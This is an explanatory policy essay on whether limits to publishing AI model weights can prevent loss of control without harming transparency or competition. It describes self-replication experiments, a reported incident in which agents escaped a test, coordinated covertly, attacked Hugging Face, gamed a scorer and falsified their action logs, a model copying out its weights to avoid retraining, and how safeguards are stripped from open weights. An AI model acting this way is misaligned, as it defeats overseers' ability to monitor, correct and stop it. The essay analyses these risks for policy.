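# Limits on open release of AI models: loss of control, transparency and competition

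## What is released with an AI model, and what a rule can limit

Open release means publishing parts of a trained AI model so that outsiders can run, study or change it. Most disputes about it concern the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Some governments and researchers want to limit the publication of powerful models' weights and training data, partly to prevent misuse, meaning deliberate harm done with an AI system. They also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Open release bears on loss of control mainly through networked AI, meaning agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that act, copy themselves or coordinate across many connected computers.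 Critics reply that limits on release would hide AI from outside scrutiny and strengthen the few firms that own the leading models.

### The parts of a release

A developer can publish or withhold each part of a model separately. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, counts eight components, from computing hardware and data to the people who do the work, and criticises policymakers for treating openness as all or nothing. The weights, training data, training code, documentation and licence matter most for a rule on release.

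A model's weights are files that let anyone who has them run the model and fine-tune it, that is, train it further so that it behaves differently, at a small fraction of the original cost. Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that the weights are enough to tinker with a model, but rebuilding it requires the data. Anyone who wants to change a model's basic design, or train a larger successor from scratch, needs the data, and nobody can reliably recover it from the weights, because training compresses the data and discards much of it. But a rival can reproduce a good part of a model's ability without its data or weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

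Training code processes the data and runs the training, with all the settings the developer chose. Documentation covers technical reports, training logs and safety test results. The licence sets the legal terms of use, but it restrains only people who obey it. Nobel and colleagues give the example of "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model from which outsiders had stripped the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing harmful things). This misuse plausibly breached Meta's licence, but the licence did not prevent it.

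### From internal use to full publication

Releases range from fully closed to fully open. The most closed option is for a developer to use a model only inside the company. Under structured access, approved people study or use the model under conditions but never receive the weights. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Anthropic has handled its Mythos Preview model this way, allowing selected organisations to use it for defensive security work. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and the public sends requests to it through a website or an API, which lets other programs connect to it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public. In the most open release, the developer publishes everything, including the weights, data and code.

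One model can move along this range quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Before 27 July, Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights.

A release limit is a rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing weights or training data. Governments and developers can both set such limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did so on 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes a policy under which approval to host a model does not authorise publishing its weights. DeepSeek plans to test candidates for download with the protections of its online service switched off, because a downloaded copy does not include them. The company has not withheld any particular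 model's weights under the policy. The policy's four areas of risk are cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, making it one of the few release limits to name loss of control.

Any such rule needs a trigger. DeepSeek sorts models into three levels by their capability in each risk area. A legislator may prefer a compute threshold, which applies the rule once training a model uses a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is a less precise guide to what the model can do.

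Publishing a model also doesn't mean that everyone can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a component available from making it accessible. By its figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers, and DeepSeek v3 took about $256,000 of newer H200 chips. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes. A rough calculation using the paper's rule of thumb for memory and its chip prices suggests they would need around fourteen H200s, costing about $450,000, though renting is cheaper at the start. Both a criminal and a runaway copy of the model would need this hardware, so the requirement affects the risk of both misuse and loss of control. Smaller models need far less, however, and small distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer.

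### Open-weight is not open source

"Open source" is a software term. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term's standard definition, published a version for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters (including the weights), the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

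The definition does not require developers to release all their training data. In its published answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative explains that it wanted open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing records. Developers must share the data they legally can, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail. This compromise is still contested, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) records the objection that data plays the role of source code, since the weights encode statistical patterns drawn from it.

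Two current models show how widely releases can differ. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, along with a technical report and parts of the company's infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). K2-Horizon is a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists nearly everything that went into the models.

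| Part | Kimi K3 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model, 1.56 TB | Six models, the largest 758 GB, and 380 checkpoints saved during training |
| Training data | None listed | 21.6 TB, and programs that regenerate the data for later training stages |
| Code | Parts of the infrastructure | Data processing, training and evaluation, in 17 repositories |
| Documentation | Technical report | Technical report and logs of 58 training runs |
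| Licence | Moonshot's own | Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0, both standard open licences |

Kimi K3 would fail the definition on its licence alone. Under the terms that Moonshot AI attached to the files, a business that sells access to language models, and that has with its affiliates more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. That is asking permission. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials. Others are looser. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* has the wrong term in its title, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts Kimi as both. (Some developers blur the line on purpose, to earn credit for openness they do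 not practise.)

Confusing "open source" with "open weight" can change which models a rule covers. Nobel and colleagues find that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan treats the two terms as equivalent, and that the most comprehensive US policy report on the subject, from 2024, dealt almost entirely with weights. A limit or exemption for "open source" models could cover K2-Horizon but not Kimi K3, even though K3 is larger and anyone may download either.

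### Who publishes strong models, and why

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. These companies include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Z.AI, which published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. At release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). In the United States, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer open-weight models alongside their closed ones. Fully open models come mainly from universities and non-profits, such as the team behind K2-Horizon and the American institute Ai2. In its makers' own tests, the largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second among five open models on most coding and agent tasks but is clearly weak in expert science, so fully open models are no longer necessarily weak overall.

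Publishers release open models for different reasons. Moonshot earns money from the model it gives away. It was the model's only host for eleven days, and its licence leads large resellers to negotiate with it. Ai2 publishes to support scientific research. Its *Open by design* (2026) argues that researchers without a model's weights, data and methods are studying a black box, and reports $152 million in support from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia. There is also demand for open models. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists several reasons organisations want them: the price of frontier models, control over their own data, freedom to modify the models, and less dependence on a few foreign or proprietary suppliers.

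By the end of 2026 some of these publishers were restricting their releases. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. These steps respond to fears of misuse and of losing a strategic asset. Few large AI companies want an outright ban on open weights, so the open question is which limits should apply to which models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July not to forbid open weights; Anthropic did not sign but also opposed a blanket ban, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported.

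### The claim under test

Defenders of limits hold that a well-made rule can prevent loss of control without hiding AI from scrutiny or entrenching the leading firms. That claim rests on four premises:

1. Publishing weights or training data adds materially to the risk of loss of control.
2. A rule can stop publication, or delay it long enough to be useful.
3. The rule need not reduce transparency.
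4. The rule need not strengthen dominant firms.

If publication adds little risk, or if no rule can prevent it, a limit gives no protection against loss of control, whatever its effects on transparency and competition. The premises about those effects are only that a limit "need not" reduce transparency or competition. A limit that would reduce either by itself might still satisfy these premises if a government can pair it with another measure that makes up the loss.

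The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk this adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Evidence that publication adds to the risk of losing control would be an incident or experiment in which a system escaped control and published weights made the difference. The security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, but that is misuse rather than loss of control. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, which does bear on loss of control. However, hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic also escaped their controls over the summer and attacked outside websites, so Kimi K3's escape alone does not show that open weights made the difference. Some evidence may favour publication. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models,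 Hugging Face staff investigated with open-weight models after the safeguards on closed ones had blocked the work.

Whether a rule can hold back publication depends on law and timing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the fact that developers lose control once weights are public, so a limit has to apply before then. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. The relevant evidence is the text of the rules, how they have been enforced, and how quickly a substitute appears. A substitute is another way to get a comparable capability, such as a foreign open model, theft or a rival's service. Whether a delay is useful should be judged against the gap between open and closed models, which was about three months according to a 2025 estimate cited by Nobel and colleagues.

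Transparency rules require developers to disclose facts about their models, such as what data they used, how the models performed in safety tests and what went wrong after release. They can apply to hosted models too, since developers can disclose these facts without releasing the weights. To judge whether such rules could make up for a limit on release, one would compare what outsiders have discovered using weights and data with what they have discovered through hosted or structured access. The answer may differ by component. Nobel and colleagues point out that a researcher with only the weights can detect a bias in a model's answers but can only guess where in the training it arose.

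Competition policy is the law and enforcement that governments use to keep firms from gaining or abusing market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to rivals. Its tools include merger control, penalties for abusing a dominant position and orders to give competitors access on fair terms. The useful evidence here is prices, market shares and the entry of new firms before and after open releases, along with economic models of what a limit would change. An open release does not necessarily lower prices. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights, and most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did.

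## How AI could escape control, and which routes need published weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, counts an escape as loss of control only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Agents have already evaded their restrictions for days at a time, but those episodes ended, so they did not meet this strict condition.

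Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for an AI system to escape control. The system must have the necessary abilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving its overseers, evading monitoring and copying itself. It must tend to use them against people's intentions, either because someone directs it to or because training gave it goals its developers did not want. And people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do serious damage. Publishing a model's weights mostly affects the last two conditions, because strangers can then retrain the model, strip its safeguards and decide what to connect it to. Publication does not by itself make the model more able.

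In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Experts disagreed about whether AI systems would ever reach those levels. The group based its judgment partly on agents losing track of long tasks and often failing to adapt to unexpected obstacles, but events in July considerably weakened that part of the reasoning. Their account also covers only active loss of control, not the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Passive loss of control could happen with both hosted and open-weight models.

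### Misuse, accident and theft

Somebody still controls the AI system in cases of misuse, accident and theft of weights. In misuse, a person deliberately directs the system towards harm. An accident is harm that nobody wants, but people can still switch the system off. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody intended that output, and the developer could withdraw the product. When weights are stolen, control of the model passes from its developer to the thief.

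An event can begin as misuse and become loss of control. Suppose a man tells an agent to keep copying itself from server to server, and a week later he wants to stop it and can't. Launching it was misuse if he meant harm, but he may have had another motive. Bengio and colleagues list emotional attachment to a system and a belief that people should have less control over AI among the possible motives. Whatever he intended, it is loss of control once nobody can remove the copies without enormous expense. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, treat the deliberate release of such an "AI worm" separately from an agent that spreads on its own initiative. The distinction matters for predicting how likely each is, but it matters much less to the people cleaning up, who would have to remove the same copies from the same machines in either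 case.

Much of the alarming evidence about open models does not show a model escaping control. CBS News reported that the security firm Mindgard spent a week breaking down the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, until the model gave instructions for making bombs and nerve agents and set up a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. A Mindgard researcher warned that such an agent could in theory spawn a swarm of others. But Mindgard set up and ran the whole exercise, and no swarm appeared, so it is evidence about misuse.

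### Four routes

Published weights matter to some ways of losing control far more than to others.

| Route | What the system must be able to do | Does it need published weights? | Who could shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator runs an autonomous agent without oversight | Work alone for long periods and act through outside tools | No, but with them there is no provider to step in | The operator, the owner of the computers and, for a hosted model, its provider |
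| A system copies itself to other machines | Get into new computers, move the weights there and start a working copy | It needs weights it can reach, whether published or stolen | The owner of each machine, one copy at a time |
| A developer's own agents exceed their limits | Get around restrictions inside the company | No | The developer, once it notices |
| Many agents coordinate over a network | Find one another, share information and divide up work | No | One provider if all the agents run on its servers; otherwise no single party |

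An operator can lose control of an agent by not watching it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade autonomy from 0, where a system only answers prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment. A level 3 system already works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. People can give that authority to a hosted model as easily as to a downloaded one, but the provider of a hosted model can still watch the traffic, slow it down or close the account, even if the operator is asleep or doesn't care. With a downloaded model, only the operator and the owner of the computers can step in, and the owner may be a cloud company that doesn't know what its customer is running.

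An agent built on a hosted model is a program that sends text to the provider's servers and carries out what comes back. It could copy that program onto a hundred machines, but every copy would stop working if the provider refused its requests. To become independent of the provider, the agent needs the model's weights on hardware it can use. A closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, while an open-weight model's weights are already on the machine where it runs and usually on a public website.

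A developer's own agents run inside the company before anyone decides whether to release the model, so a rule on publication doesn't restrict them. Agents can also coordinate inside a company, but if a thousand of them start working together on its servers, the company can stop them all at once. If they ran on models downloaded by different people in different countries, stopping them would require every owner's cooperation, or police action against those who refused.

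### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Some of its tests are simplified versions of self-replication, in which a model has to spread across computers by itself. The institute normally runs each task ten times per model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

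These results come from controlled settings. The institute does not publish the details of high-risk tasks, so outsiders cannot judge how closely these tasks resemble a real escape. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. The institute had also seen no model try to replicate without prompting.

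High scores on separate skills can exaggerate the danger. Air and colleagues describe an earlier set of tests, RepliBench, that split replication into obtaining resources, extracting weights, installing them on new hardware and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. But an escape requires all of these skills in sequence, and four independent steps that each succeed half the time will all succeed only about 6% of the time.

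Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, therefore tested the whole sequence. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto it, and start a new copy that answered requests. Open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen's instead.

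| Model | Weights | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when the model did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
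| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates. Those rates are the better guide to what an open-weight model could do, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. Refusals matter more for a hosted model, though users can sometimes get around them by rewording the request. With refusals treated this way, the small Qwen3.6-27B did better than GPT-5.4, a model from one of the leading laboratories, but the samples are too small to measure the gap precisely.

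Published weights could also matter when a closed model escapes but cannot take its own weights along, because it could still use a published model to leave weaker, independent agents behind. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, was the best of all at setting up copies, and the copies were of Qwen. In some runs the agent worked out that Qwen was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of transferring the files from its own machine.

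Copies can make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers ended the experiment. A population of copies grows if the chance that each attempt works, multiplied by the number of attempts a copy gets before someone removes it, is more than one. When Air and colleagues had each copy of the larger Qwen3.5 model launch the next attack itself, 2 of 32 attempts produced a working copy, so each copy would need about 16 attempts to replace itself. It would probably have time for them, since a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite.

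Few servers on the internet have the chips to run these models, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones an agent can reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck to its spread. Their experiment did not test this, because the prompt named the target and every target had the necessary chips, one easy weakness and no defences. The constraint is tighter for the strongest open models. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 chips. Kimi K3 takes up thirteen times as much space and would need a small cluster, so a runaway copy of it could run in far fewer places.

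All of this evidence concerns whether a model can replicate when told to. There is less evidence about whether models would try without being told, and it comes mostly from contrived situations. Air and colleagues cite one study in which over half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. In another study, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents about harmful retraining, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Developers have relaxed their rules on replication. Anthropic no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger a stricter tier of its safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

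### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents exceeded their limits and coordinated on a large scale during a test of how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to its technical report, the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release. The prototype drove most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

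*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour, based on about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

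Many of these agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but still joined it. One agent acted as a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own task by running experiments to collect information for the group. Persistence at a badly specified task was enough for this to happen, and no agent needed to want to escape or do harm.

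In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had in places made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. These falsifications were minor, but they are the most worrying detail for oversight because developers rely on such records to find out what their agents have done. A capable system that could rewrite its records at will would be much harder to bring back under control.

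The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also set the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which leaves OpenAI as the main source on the weeks before and on its own response.

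Those weeks show how long a company can take to notice a problem. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were using shared systems to leave notes for one another as early as May. Later that month an internal team observed an agent using a shared system this way, along with instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents overloaded a shared system on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline the next day, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings like these.

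Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told this had already been done. By then the attack was over. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

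The incident was not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, since people regained control with modest effort. But for about a week, the only company that could have switched off every agent did not know there was anything to switch off. Keeping weights private preserves a central off switch, but this helps only if someone notices when to use it.

Because both models were closed, a limit on open release would not have affected the attack, but it might have hindered the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first sent its attack logs to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which let it work through more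 than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days and kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

This is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that everyone must be able to download one. A provider could have given Hugging Face a version of a closed model with fewer restrictions, although arranging that during an attack would have taken time, and the logs would probably still have gone to an outside company. Hugging Face denies that its experience is an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to have a model vetted and ready before an incident. They can do this with open models already in circulation, whatever happens to future releases.

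Anthropic's Mythos model also got out of a test environment in 2026, as OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3 did. Air and colleagues mention that it found and exploited real weaknesses to do so, without moving any weights. None of these cases shows an open-weight system continuing to run somewhere that nobody could reach.

### Which danger is nearer

If the attack on Hugging Face came from a closed developer, the leading laboratories may be the more immediate danger. They have their strongest models before anyone else can use them. They run these models in very large numbers, sometimes with safeguards off, and close to valuable internal systems. They also train the models to keep going on long tasks, and OpenAI's report acknowledges that this persistence is useful but can make misaligned behaviour worse. Limits on publication do not affect any of this. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on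 the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to make its goals match people's intentions. On that view, the companies do not have the problem under control, and hobbyists are not the only danger.

The obvious reply is that anyone will later be able to download what only the laboratories have today. The UK AI Security Institute cites external estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. In Air and colleagues' tests, published in May 2026, a Qwen model that runs on one chip produced a working copy in 33% of the runs where it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, a leading closed model from a year earlier. The post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the protections closed developers rely on against misuse and loss of control will not carry over to open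 models, because users can remove them and many developers of open models include few to begin with.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* answers that if the closed models are aligned by then, their lead of about six months gives them time to warn people, prepare defences and plan, and defenders will still have the advantage afterwards. That is a large condition, because the same essay holds that nobody knows how to meet it. Warnings also depend on laboratories noticing what their models do. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in mid-May, but the company did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a delay of more than two months, or over a third of the lead the essay counts on.

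Both positions can be right, because they concern different routes. Agents at closed laboratories have already attacked an outside company. The danger from open models running beyond anyone's reach is still a forecast, and it depends on how easily an agent could find suitable hardware. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace the causes of such incidents, with access that extends to a developer's training data. Those investigations would help with agents inside a company, but not with a model already in circulation. OpenAI can keep the prototype behind the July attack on its own servers, or delete it. If another company publishes an equally capable model next year, nobody will be able to confine it or delete every copy.

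## What a developer can no longer do after publishing weights

The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #179 Part 1* that OpenAI has permanently deactivated the research prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer do this, and it also loses several lesser forms of control over the model.

### The powers a host keeps

A provider that monitors the traffic to its model can spot signs of trouble, such as one account running hundreds of agents that message each other. It can cap the number of requests per minute, which slows a runaway process while ordinary customers carry on. It can also choose who gets an account and suspend accounts later. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, and the model found 81 previously unknown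 serious flaws in Firefox during testing.

The provider of a hosted model can correct or withdraw it without its customers' consent. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down until the public can download the weights. After that, the developer can do none of these things to other people's copies.

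Much of a hosted model's safety depends on programs outside its weights that screen requests and answers. The index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), therefore distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model itself. A developer can release its screening programs along with the weights, but as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone running the model can easily disable them.

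Vetting and suspending customers mostly guard against misuse. Rate limits, corrections and withdrawal work even when nobody means harm, so they matter most for loss of control.

### The same fault in two models

Suppose two companies launch equally capable agents on the same Monday, one as a hosted model and the other with open weights. A week later, users report the same fault in both. When the agent has the password to a cloud account, it sometimes rents extra machines and starts more copies of itself to finish a job, and the copies keep working after the user presses stop. The times below are invented to show what each company could do.

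| Time since the report | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The provider searches its records and finds the accounts where this is happening. | The publisher reproduces the fault on its own copy. It may know how often people downloaded the files, but not who is running them. |
| 3 hours | The provider suspends those accounts and blocks agents from renting machines. | The publisher posts a warning and removes the files from its download page. People who have them can still use and share them. |
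| 12 hours | The provider restores the previous version for everyone. | The publisher contacts other companies that host the model. Each decides for itself whether to stop. |
| 1 day | Customers look for leftover machines. Stray agents no longer get answers from the faulty model. | Users who saw the warning stop their agents. Cloud companies shut down the copies they can find. The rest keep running. |
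| 1 week | The provider launches a corrected model, and every customer gets it. | The publisher releases corrected weights. Only people who choose to install them get the correction. |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, with an earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that had more than 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Neither model had escaped anyone's control, so the comparison shows only how much easier a hosted model is to correct.

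Open weights have an advantage in this example too. A skilled user can study the fault and repair a local copy without waiting for the publisher, while customers of the hosted model depend on the provider to admit the problem and fix it.

A developer can temporarily keep the control it has as a model's host by delaying the release of the weights. Moonshot's delay with Kimi K3 was long enough to catch a fault that appeared after a week. But a developer cannot learn from a trial period on its own servers how the model will behave after other people retrain it.

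### Do safeguards survive in published weights?

Published weights retain the model's training to refuse some requests, but other people can remove it. In May 2026 the Financial Times used freely available software to do this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The software's creator said it had produced more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them. He also said he had removed the refusal training from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, 2026).

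Those counts are the creator's own, and the article gives no success rate or number of prompts. It shows that refusals can be removed quickly, but not how completely. Google replied that this is a known problem for all open models and that the company tests its models before launch. The article concerns misuse, but the same software could remove the refusals that prevented self-replication in some of Air and colleagues' runs.

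Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical experts, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking.

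The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities, but its dangerous skills improved less. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the others. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

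OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Its safety advisers concluded that the altered gpt-oss was below that level too, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company released the model. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

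This test was more demanding than most that publishers report, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models they used for comparison, so the comparison understates how dangerous those models could become. They also used fairly simple tools, and an attacker with better ones might get more out of gpt-oss. They warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because each release can look harmless compared with the last even as a series of releases brings open models to a dangerous level.

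O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. In the version with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

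The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test and showed no clear loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the kind of material the filter had removed, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after their initial training.

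That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power. The series of biology and other datasets they used had cost over $200,000 to create, including the tests, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. An added safeguard prevented this at first, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. The models were small and had not been trained as chatbots or agents, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

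Filtering worked less well for gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved several of the model's biology datasets, yet it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The benefit may depend on how thoroughly a developer filters.

### What remains unsolved

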